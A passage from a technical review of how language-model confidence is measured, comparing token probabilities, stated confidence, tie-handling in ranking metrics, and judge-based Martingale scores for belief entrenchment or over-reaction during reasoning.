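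Each of these contexts influences the score. Kim and Kang also collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction alone. In the bare context, the two sets had almost the same average token score. In the Guess slot, the answers the models had written there scored 0.187 higher than the others. This is expected because the models had written the most probable token at each step. A cut-off that works for a model's own answers will therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

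Recalibration doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and Kang fitted the best order-preserving conversion from token scores to probabilities in each context. In the bare context, the conversion fitted in the Guess slot gave a Brier score 0.124 worse than the conversion fitted in the bare context itself. The reverse transfer worsened the score by 0.149. Anyone who uses token scores to decide when a model should abstain has to set the cut-off with the prompt that the system will use.

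Other choices mattered less on average, though not in every case. A stricter rule for marking answers lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.39 in the 15 settings without TruthfulQA. It changed the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context, where accuracy usually lay between a low token score and a high stated confidence. The gap changed by only 0.005 in the Guess slot, where the token score and stated confidence were both already too high.

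The rule for combining token probabilities can also greatly change the measured calibration error. When Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3 on school mathematics, the product of the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.077, compared with 0.724 for the length-normalised version. Their AUROCs were almost the same (0.698 and 0.706). GPT-3 got only 12% of these problems right, so the product, which is small for any long reply, happened to be close to the model's accuracy.

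### What moves stated confidence

Changing the context of the token score does not affect the stated confidence, but stated confidence can differ between correct forms of the same answer. Kim and Kang placed various answers after "Guess:" and had the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The models' own answers also used the standard form much more often than the alternative.

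Stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Models stated only 0.056 more confidence in the standard correct answer than in a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. On TriviaQA, when Kim and Kang used the alternative form of the correct answer, the wrong answers received more confidence on average. Absurd answers, borrowed from unrelated questions, received only 0.183. When a model had originally been wrong, it stated 0.044 more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's, even though the prompt did not identify the source.

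The position of the answer in the conversation has a larger effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes tests on six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each option of a multiple-choice question was placed either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and the model's confidence in it was then elicited. Confidence was higher when the option was in the model's reply, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal phrases. Because all four options were tested, most of the answers placed in the model's reply were ones it would not have chosen. The effect varied greatly between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, stated percentages were only 1.5 points higher.

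Experiments on a model's internals suggest why stated and token-based confidence can differ. Kumaran and colleagues altered activations at the last token before the answer, from which the model computes the probabilities of the answer's first token. This did not change stated confidence, but altering activations just after the answer did. They conclude that stated confidence comes from a later assessment of how well the answer fits the question, separate from the process that generated the answer.

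### Round numbers and tied readings

Models also state few different numbers. Xiong and colleagues found that the stated percentages were typically multiples of five, mostly between 80 and 100. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of 95%. They found the same pattern on three other tasks and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning.

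Such clustering limits where a user can set a cutoff for rejecting answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's classifications left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To get above 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because no stated value gave a cutoff in between.

Stated confidence that barely varies also distorts the measures researchers use to compare methods. In an extreme case from Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of mathematics problems and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong.

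Measures of ranking can also mislead. A common one, AUARC, is the area under a curve that shows accuracy on the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the user has rejected everything. If a model is right 70% of the time and always states 95%, the user can only keep all its answers or reject them all, so the curve has two points, at 0.7 and 1. The area is 0.85 if an analyst joins them with a straight line (linear interpolation), but 0.70 if the curve stays at 0.7 until the next possible cut-off (stepwise interpolation). Random confidences that were all different would score about 0.70 under either rule, so linear interpolation raises the model's score just because it repeats one number.

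Merdjanovska and colleagues found this effect in real comparisons. The table shows AUARC for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks.

| Method | Linear | Rank | Stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, best of two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Stated confidence averaged over four samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
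| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Agreement among four samples ranks first with straight lines and last with steps, although the answers and confidences are the same in both columns. Agreement can take only a few values, so many answers tie, and straight lines raise its score the most. Token probabilities hardly ever tie, and their score doesn't change. The stepwise version is correct, because a user can't reject part of a tied group on the basis of confidence.

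Some analyses need a complete ranking, so they have to break ties. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes a model that classified images of bowel tissue. Its stated confidence took four values, and more than 91% of readings were tied. If a program leaves tied images in file order and the file lists easy images first, the stated confidence will seem to have identified the easy images. The researchers broke ties at random 200 times and averaged the results.

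Merdjanovska and colleagues reduce the clustering by using the probabilities of the digits that the model writes. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the reading is

$$(0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 80) + 0.8 \times 5 = 91$$

For the film reviews, this produced 630 different values instead of eight, and a user could get above 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the classifications. Across the four tasks, AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736. ECE was almost unchanged (0.234 against 0.235), so the method did not reduce overconfidence.

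The scale on which a model states its confidence also affects the results. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. On a scale from 0 to 20, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.051, and every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

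Part of the fall in ECE depends on the binning method. When each bin held the same number of answers instead of spanning the same width, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.051 on the longer scale and 0.048 on the shorter one. The models also adapted poorly to unusual scales. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, their ratings still clustered near the top and became less informative. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range.

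### Which comparisons hold up

In these tests, neither stated confidence nor token probabilities were consistently better calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages for all six models in their usual chat format, contrary to what Tian and colleagues found. But the six-model study scored all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, so it penalised high confidence more heavily than a study that scores only the model's best guess.

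The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that for short factual answers the token score ranks answers at least about as well as stated confidence does, provided the researcher reads it in the prompt that produced the answer. In Kim and Kang's second set of answers, token scores read this way had an AUROC of 0.775, against 0.708 for stated confidence. This does not extend to every task. In the classification tasks of Merdjanovska and colleagues, token probabilities had a lower AUROC than stated confidence (0.623 against 0.661), and in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) they had the lowest AUROC of the single-source methods.

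The advantage of agreement among samples also depends on the task. It was large in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 generated separate reasoning for each answer and its mistakes tended to differ. In classification, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.573.

Context matters less for multiple-choice questions. When Kim and Kang had the models answer with a letter, changing the context never changed which method had the better AUROC. The ECE gap changed little for four of the five models but a lot for Qwen3.5-9B. In this format, even the bare context includes an instruction to give only the letter, so few alternative wordings take probability away from the answer.

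Two conclusions about the models hold across methods. In all six pairs tested in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the instruction-tuned model, which developers had trained to follow requests, had a higher ECE than its base model, whether the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters, P(True), percentages or phrases. Models' stated confidence also usually exceeds their accuracy, both in the older models that Xiong and colleagues tested and in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap depends on the prompt and the scale, so it can't be compared between studies that used different ones.

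Kim and Kang's context effect does not seem to weaken in larger models. In Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the ECE gap moved by an average of 0.354, 0.359 and 0.337, more than in the smaller models, and the token score ranked answers better in the Guess slot in every setting. In base models, the effect was about half as large, and AUROC improved in only 9 of 20 settings. This suggests that chat training contributes to the effect, although three of the five base models often did not follow the requested format, and most of their data was lost.

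The picture is less clear for the most capable current models. Many are closed, and Merdjanovska and colleagues point out that interfaces such as Claude's do not return token probabilities, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Current models also often reason at length before they answer, while Kim and Kang used short answers without reasoning. With long reasoning, the text before the answer includes the model's own argument for it, which probably matters more than the wording of the prompt.

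*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) offers some evidence from tests of how well reasoning models detect unsafe or false text. With a cut-off that allowed 1% false alarms, stated confidence caught an average of 15.5% of the real cases with reasoning and 10% without. Token scores did better. Stated confidence may do worse partly because its values cluster. If a model gives its top value to 5% of the harmless texts, any cut-off that flags texts with that value will produce at least 5% false alarms.

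*CALIBER* (2026) describes a trend towards rewarding reasoning models for calibrated stated confidence, often with a Brier term like the one Damani and colleagues used. This training could make stated confidence much better than in the studies above without improving token-based confidence, so comparisons from 2023 or 2024 are a poor guide to models trained this way.

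## Entrenchment or over-reaction in beliefs extracted by a judge

The view a model expresses can change as it reasons towards an answer, so researchers ask whether it changes its mind rationally, as well as whether its final confidence is right. Two studies used a second model, the judge, to read beliefs from the reasoning text at successive points, and reached opposite conclusions. A study by He and colleagues found that models entrench, moving further towards whatever they already believed. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models over-react, changing their beliefs more than new evidence justifies.

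### The Martingale score

Both studies start from the martingale property, under which a Bayesian's present belief does not predict whether the next change will be up or down. He and colleagues test this by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief. If $r_0$ is one reading and $r_1$ is the next, the line is

$$r_1 - r_0 = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r_0 + \varepsilon$$

The Martingale score $M$ is the estimated slope $\beta_1$, which equals

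$$M = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_1 - r_0,\; r_0)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_0)}$$

Suppose a model starts at 0.8 on half of the questions and at 0.2 on the other half. If reasoning moves the averages to 0.86 and 0.14, the changes are +0.06 and −0.06. They differ by 0.12 and the starting points differ by 0.6, so the score is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. A positive score indicates entrenchment. If the averages move to 0.74 and 0.26, the score is −0.2. Akke and colleagues treat negative scores as over-reaction, because a belief that moves too far on one piece of evidence tends to move back when more arrives.

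The score describes a whole set of questions because no formula can tell from a single case whether someone became more confident for good reason or out of stubbornness. Over many cases, a Bayesian with well-calibrated starting credences should not strengthen its initial views more than it weakens them.

Poorly calibrated starting credences also affect the score. If an agent puts 0.6 on claims of which 90% are true and 0.4 on claims of which 10% are true, learning the truth will mostly raise its high credences and lower its low ones, so the score is positive. Starting credences that are too extreme produce a negative score.

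### Entrenchment in reasoning without new data

He et al. had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason step by step on three tasks: forecasting real events, assessing opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and deciding whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models did this with no system prompt, with a prompt that encouraged them to doubt their views, and with a prompt that told them to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o then rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1.

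Of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt, 51 had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. On the opinion questions, a belief that was 0.1 higher was followed, on average, by a change about 0.01 more positive at the next reasoning step. Because the scores are for a single step, the effect can build up over several.

If the score measures entrenchment, prompting a model to argue only for its existing belief should raise it. On forecasts, this prompt raised the score of five of the six models compared with no prompt. On papers, it lowered the score of four of the six, and the only three negative scores among the 54 come from this condition. The one-sided text may have pushed the judge's first readings close to 0 or 1, leaving later readings little room to go further. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against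 treating the score as a simple measure of stubbornness.

He et al. also had two copies of a model debate each question. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, though none differed significantly from zero. Because the copies argued opposite sides, it is unclear whether the judge's estimates reflected any belief other than its own.

To validate the score further, He and colleagues compared its distance from zero with forecasting accuracy. In step-by-step forecasts, a score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the result of always forecasting 0.5, while a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. They found no such link for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard.

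The link suggests that the score is related to real forecasting problems, but it does not show that the model's credence is moving. If a model's writing became more assertive without good reason, the judge's final readings would be too extreme. That would raise the Martingale score and worsen the Brier score, if both use the same readings.

### Over-reaction to experimental results

In the study by Akke and colleagues, the models received new data between readings. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments in seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials science. In one dataset, the task was to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction by choosing a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a temperature and a concentration. The model could test 50 of the 1,728 combinations, in ten rounds of five, and it saw the results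 of each round before planning the next.

Akke and colleagues measured beliefs in two ways. In one, GPT-5-mini read the reasoning from each round and, for each choice such as the ligand, divided a probability of 1 among the options according to how likely the model thought each was to be the best. The other method used only the experiments that the model proposed. It mixed each option's share of the batch with an equal share for every option. If 3 of 5 proposed experiments use the same ligand, out of 12 available, its "action belief" is

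$$\frac{12}{17}\times\frac{1}{12} + \frac{5}{17}\times\frac{3}{5} = \frac{4}{17} \approx 0.24$$

while a ligand that the model did not propose gets 1/17, or about 0.06. The search space of one dataset made its beliefs too hard to read, so the belief analysis covers six of the seven.

The Martingale scores were negative at every step. Akke and colleagues also used a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If a belief about two options goes from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the movement is 0.32 and uncertainty also falls by 0.32, from 0.50 to 0.18. If the belief then returns to 0.5 and 0.5, the total movement is 0.64, but uncertainty is back where it started. A Bayesian's movement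 equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, so repeated swings like this indicate over-reaction. The models' beliefs also moved too much by this test, and the first update was about three times as large as later ones.

Overconfident priors could explain negative scores without over-reaction, as with the extreme starting credences above. Akke and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. In one version of the task, they removed the chemistry and gave the options arbitrary names, using plants for the bases and vehicles for the ligands. The models could hardly have had strong priors about whether "Spruce" would beat "Dogwood", yet the scores were still negative.

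Akke and colleagues' conclusion that the results rule out entrenchment is too broad, because the score averages over many options and can miss one that a model neglects. When GPT-5.4 was given the real names of the ligands, it used the well-known X-Phos in 63% of its choices and the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, in under 6%. With arbitrary names, the shares were 12% and 49%. In a fifth of its campaigns with real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh. A model can over-react to most of its data and still hold on to a prior preference that keeps it from choosing the best option.

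### Noise makes a Bayesian look over-reactive

Akke and colleagues noticed that random errors in the readings produce negative Martingale scores even for a perfect Bayesian. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the true credences at two successive points, and let the judge's readings be $r_0 = c_0 + e_0$ and $r_1 = c_1 + e_1$. The errors average zero, have variance $\sigma^2$, and are independent of the credences and of each other. Then

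$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1 - r_0,\; r_0) = \mathrm{Cov}(c_1 - c_0,\; c_0) - \sigma^2$$

The error $e_0$ appears with a minus sign in the change and with a plus sign in the starting point, which is where the $-\sigma^2$ comes from. For a Bayesian, the covariance between the true change and the starting credence is zero, so

$$M = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(c_0) + \sigma^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the errors and 0.25 for the credences, the score is −0.0025/(0.0625 + 0.0025), or about −0.04. He and colleagues found an average score of the same size for forecasts, but it was positive.

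To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one step earlier as an instrument, a variable that is related to the true credence but not to the error that causes the problem. Their corrected score is

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_{t+1} - r_t,\; r_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(r_t,\; r_{t-1})}$$

The change from $t$ to $t+1$ contains the errors at those two steps, but not the error at $t-1$, so the $-\sigma^2$ term disappears. They tested the correction on a simulated Bayesian with noise added to its beliefs. The uncorrected score was −0.035, close to the −0.040 the formula predicted, and the corrected score was +0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero. The models' scores stayed negative after the correction, so independent noise does not explain the over-reaction.

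The correction assumes that errors average zero at every level of credence and that an error at one step does not carry over to the next. The first assumption cannot hold exactly near 0 and 1, where a reading can only err in one direction, but the correction still worked when Akke and colleagues simulated a Bayesian with many beliefs near these limits. The second assumption is harder to defend, because a judge that misreads a model's opinion of a ligand in one round may do so again in the next. A constant error cancels out of the change in credence. But if half of each error carries over, a Bayesian with the standard deviations used above gets a corrected score of about −0.01 instead of zero.

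The action beliefs can't settle the matter either. They gave the same negative scores, and their correlation with the judge's readings was 0.76. But a model may also propose an experiment to learn about an untested option, and 92% of the reasoning texts mentioned exploring. If the model deliberately varies its choices from round to round, the action belief changes even when its credence doesn't, and each round's deviation depends on the last. Akke and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlation may arise partly because the judge could see the final choices in the reasoning.

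Noise lowers the scores, so it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. If their readings contained independent noise, correcting for it would make their scores more positive and widen the gap between the two studies' scores.

### A changing scale makes a Bayesian look entrenched

A change in the judge's scale could produce positive scores. Neither study works through this possibility, so the derivation and numbers here are an illustration. As in the earlier equation for offsets and slopes, let the first reading be $r_0 = a_0 + b_0 c_0$ and the last $r_1 = a_1 + b_1 c_1$, ignoring noise. For a Bayesian, the covariance between the first and last credences equals the variance of the first, so

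$$M = \frac{b_0 b_1 \mathrm{Var}(c_0) - b_0^2\, \mathrm{Var}(c_0)}{b_0^2\, \mathrm{Var}(c_0)} = \frac{b_1}{b_0} - 1$$

Suppose the judge compresses the probabilities it reads from early text, with a slope of 0.8, but reads final text with a slope of 1. A perfect Bayesian then scores 1/0.8 − 1 = +0.25. For example, if the compression is centred on 0.5, the judge reads constant credences of 0.9 and 0.1 as 0.82 and 0.18 in the early text and as 0.90 and 0.10 in the final text, so the model appears to have become more confident in both opinions.

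Much smaller changes in the slope would be enough to produce the study's scores, because each score covers a single step. If the slope rises from 0.8 to 1 over six steps, growing by about 3.8% each time, the score per step is 0.038, close to the forecast average of 0.037. The opinion questions would need a larger change, from about 0.56 to 1 over six steps, so a changing scale is less likely to explain the whole effect there.

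A scale that is wrong but constant does not have this effect, since the score is zero whenever $b_1 = b_0$. It doesn't change the sign of Augenblick and Rabin's test either, because stretching all the probabilities away from an equal split by a constant factor multiplies movement and uncertainty reduction by the same amount. A scale that widens over time raises scores, so it cannot explain the negative scores that Akke and colleagues found, although a narrowing scale could.

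A scale could widen over a text because models often reach an answer before their text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models at successive points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. A probe used the model's internal activations, a prompt forced the model to answer immediately, and a second model read the text so far. The second model could reply that the text did not yet point to an answer.

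On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the reader did so only later. In one case, the probe put over 90% on the eventual answer from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A judge that read this text step by step would probably report growing confidence in the answer, although the probe's confidence did not change.

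Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the gap nearly disappeared. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the gap remained even on hard questions. The study by He and colleagues used questions that models could not answer from memory, which may resemble the science questions more than the factual ones. The result therefore shows that early text can understate a model's belief, but not that it did so in the study by He and colleagues.

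*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) suggests that there may be no early belief to understate. A smaller version of DeepSeek R1 answered 270 questions and stated its confidence after reasoning of various lengths. With no reasoning, its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). Reasoning of 100 to 500 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.80. Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no confidence to report until it has written out some alternatives. If so, early text that sounds undecided may be accurate.

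Their experiment does not establish this, because a model could have a credence and still fail to report it in a short reply. It does show that the relationship between a judge's scores and the model's stated confidence changes with the length of the text. GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning, and its uncertainty correlated weakly with the model's stated confidence when there was little text, but at 0.57 after 3,400 tokens. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge's scores for short and long texts are on the same scale.

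The layout of the judge's prompt could also raise the score. In the prompt that He and colleagues print, the judge receives all the steps in one call and fills in a belief for each. It is told to base each belief only on the current and earlier steps, but it can also see the later ones. If the later steps influence its early readings, those readings lean in the direction the belief is about to move, and the change looks predictable.

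Suppose an early reading is a weighted average of the early credence (90%) and the final credence (10%). A Bayesian whose early credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, and whose changes in credence have a standard deviation of 0.2, would then score about +0.06, even if the judge's scale were perfect.

### What agreement between judges shows

He et al. consider it highly unlikely that judge bias caused their results, because other judges agreed with GPT-4o. Three other models' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two people, who judged 20 and 18 problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. Akke et al. compared GPT-5-mini with two other judges on one dataset and one model, and found correlations above 0.8.

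Agreement of this kind is good evidence that the readings are not arbitrary, but it does not rule out a changing scale. If early text is hesitant and later text is assertive, every judge will read low confidence at first and high confidence later, so their readings will agree even though the scale changes for all of them. The correlations also compare levels, whereas the Martingale score depends on changes between steps, and neither study reports how well judges agree about those changes.

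We can also use the correlations to estimate the noise. If two judges have independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their ratings is $\mathrm{Var}(c)/(\mathrm{Var}(c)+\sigma^2)$. By the formula for noise, a Bayesian's Martingale score would then be that correlation minus 1. With a correlation of 0.78, the score would be −0.22, far from the positive values that He and colleagues observed. Either the true entrenchment is much stronger than they report, or each judge's errors stay largely the same from step to step and cancel out. The second seems more likely, since the judge rated all the steps in one call.

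Judges can also share a bias. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave models sentences in which a speaker believes that a statement is, for example, "likely" to be true, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. The models should have ignored whether the statement was actually true, but six that otherwise agreed well with human readers answered 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones. The difference was much smaller for people. With ordinary random sampling, GPT-4o's difference was 11.4 points.

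These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that judges can agree with each other and all be wrong. Akke and colleagues' judge faced the same task, since their prompt asked for the model's belief, "not your own opinion". They found that its readings were overconfident when checked against which options were actually good, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of nearly 0.3. All the judges they tested gave the same result, and the researchers could not determine whether the models or the judges were overconfident.

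The simplest way to detect a change in the judge's scale is to insert sentences of known strength early and late in a text and check whether the judge scores them the same in both places. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* includes suitable sentences, each rated for confidence by five people. The raters gave an average of 35 out of 100 to a sentence that began "I cannot confirm the specific day" and 90 to one that began "I'm positive that". If the judge's scores for such sentences rise faster with the human ratings late in the text than early on, the judge's scale has changed.

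This would not reveal whether the text understates the model's credence. To test that, researchers could follow Boppana and colleagues by stopping the reasoning at each step and comparing the judge's reading with a forced answer or a probe. The slope of one on the other should be the same at every step. This is metric measurement invariance, with steps in place of groups. The judge should see each part of the text in a separate call, so that later steps can't influence earlier readings. The scales of the forced answer and the probe may also change between steps, so agreement between all three measures would be stronger evidence than agreement between two.

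A more direct test would use a reasoner whose credences are known. Akke and colleagues simulated a Bayesian, but it produced only numbers, to which they added noise. Researchers could have a program update correctly on draws from an urn, have a model describe each update in ordinary prose, and give the prose to the judge. If the Martingale score differed from zero by more than chance would explain, the writing or the judge would have to be responsible.

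### The reader's belief as a target in its own right

The problem of a changing scale arises only if the judge is supposed to measure the model's credence. He and colleagues say that they study expressed beliefs, partly because unjustified confidence in a text can mislead users. Their judge prompt goes further and asks for the judge's own belief in the proposition, as "an independent third-party observer", with a blank first step for the judge's belief before any reasoning. The readings therefore describe how a text changes a reader's belief. If early text leaves a reader at 0.82, then 0.82 is the correct reading, even if the model's credence is 0.90.

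*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* deliberately defines good calibration by the forecasts readers make after reading a text, because those forecasts guide their decisions.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) measures the expected calibration error (ECE) of the reader's forecasts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses three small models in place of a human audience. Each model scores a response three times, which gives both an average and a spread of perceived confidence.

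However, a reader's belief is not a reliable measure of the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read models' answers with their standard explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Their judgments had a much higher ECE than the models' own confidence, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly trusted the answers too much. Measuring readers' beliefs could therefore show much more overconfidence than measuring the model's own confidence.

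If the Martingale score is taken to measure the reader's belief, a positive score means that reading more of the text predictably strengthens the reader's initial leaning. This may be partly because the text keeps adding arguments for one side, but a Bayesian reader who knew that models write this way would expect this and give the arguments less weight. The positive scores show that GPT-4o, the reader here, did not discount the arguments enough, but they don't separate its error from that of the model that wrote the text.

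It is uncertain whether human readers respond the same way. The study by He and colleagues had only two people rate problems, and they rated few. The paper reports how their ratings correlate with GPT-4o's, but it reports no Martingale score from them. Having a larger group of people each read the reasoning one step at a time would test the claim about users directly.

### How much the tasks explain

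The studies differ in both the tasks and the way of measuring belief.

| | Study that found entrenchment | Study that found over-reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reason about a yes-or-no question | Choose experiments over ten rounds |
| New data between readings | None | Results of the last round |
| What the judge reports | Its own belief after reading | The model's belief |
| Text in each call | All steps together | One round |
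| Correction for noise | None | Earlier reading as instrument |

The difference in tasks alone could explain the opposite signs. An ideal Bayesian with no new data would not change its beliefs, because it would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew. A real model reasoning without new data can still find more arguments for its first idea, but it can over-react to new results only when it gets them, as it does when it runs experiments. The same model could therefore have both tendencies.

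Akke and colleagues favour this explanation and think their findings complement the earlier ones. They also cite research in which both people and language models over-reacted to weak evidence in card-drawing tasks, where prior knowledge didn't help. People in those tasks under-reacted to strong evidence, so the strength of the evidence may matter as much as whether there is any.

The way each study measured belief could still explain part of the difference in scores. Noise doesn't explain it, because correcting for noise would move the scores further apart. But a widening scale, or later text influencing early readings, could have raised the scores in the reasoning study, and errors that carry over between rounds could have lowered those in the study of experiments. Whether the judge is asked for its own belief or the model's could also matter, and neither study tried both questions on the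 same texts.

The experiment records would allow a fairer comparison because they contain both reasoning within each round and new data between rounds. A researcher could calculate one Martingale score for belief changes within rounds and another for changes between rounds, using the same judge and the same question for both. A positive score within rounds and a negative score between them would support the task-based explanation. If the sign instead changed with the question put to the judge, the disagreement would be at least partly due to how the beliefs were measured.

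## Belief updating read from tokens, internal states and stated numbers

Researchers can test how a model updates its beliefs by reading its token probabilities, its internal activations or the numbers it states, without using a judge. These measures have different scales, so an update that is correct on one can look too small on another or not show up at all.

### Bayes' rule on token probabilities

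Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether language models update their probabilities on new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In one of their examples, a text about literature continues "My favourite author is", and the probabilities the model gives to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words are the priors. The researchers get the posteriors by inserting "I prefer reading social observers" before that phrase and computing the probabilities again. To get the likelihoods, they name the favourite author first and compute the probability of "social observers" after each name.

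For two candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

$$\log \frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log \frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. Suppose Shakespeare starts four times as probable as Austen, and "social observers" is four times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The two authors should become equally probable, which is an update of ln 4, or 1.39, towards Austen. If Shakespeare is still twice as probable, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69, half the expected one.

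The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between observed and expected updates. Imran and colleagues calculated it for pretrained-only models from five families, using 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and preceding text. It ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion. Across models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

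Correlation doesn't measure slope, so a model that made every update half as large as it should be would still have a BCC of 1. The slope of observed on expected updates was below 1 for every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 for the smallest and largest models of each family. On this evidence, larger models follow the pattern of Bayes' rule more closely, but all the models update too little.

Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because an error measure would give uninformative models good scores. If a model gives every token the same probability, its observed and expected updates are all zero, so its error is zero too. They suspect that an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it used an error measure.

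The low slopes may not show real under-reaction. Some of the evidence consists of long sentences, whose probabilities depend on dozens of word choices that have little to do with a person's favourite author. If these choices act as noise in the expected update, they flatten the slope. If wording contributed as much variance to the expected update as content did, a model that updated perfectly on the content would have a slope of 0.5 and a BCC of 0.71. The slopes were lower for less probable evidence, which is consistent with this explanation.

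The test also compares two texts, one that names the author first and one that gives the preference first. People may not write the two orders equally often, so a model could predict text perfectly and still violate the equation. Imran and colleagues leave open whether token probabilities are a good stand-in for beliefs that a model would act on.

### Repeated answers to one question

Testing for the martingale property requires no likelihoods. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times within one text, one letter per line, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. They computed the exact probability of every option at each step. Because the answers come from the model itself, they add no new facts. An option's probability may change within a single run, but its average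 over all possible runs should equal the starting probability at every step.

Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.6. If this rises to 0.7 after it writes "A" and falls to 0.45 after it writes anything else, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, which matches the starting probability, as it should. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.72, and the rise of 0.12 is drift that a Bayesian would have anticipated. Kim and colleagues measure expected martingale drift, which is the distance between the probabilities for the next answer and the average probabilities for an answer several steps later, given the same answers so far.

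The averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They drifted much less when the prompt already contained five of the model's answers to the plain question. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. High probabilities could keep falling and low ones rising while the average stayed the same.

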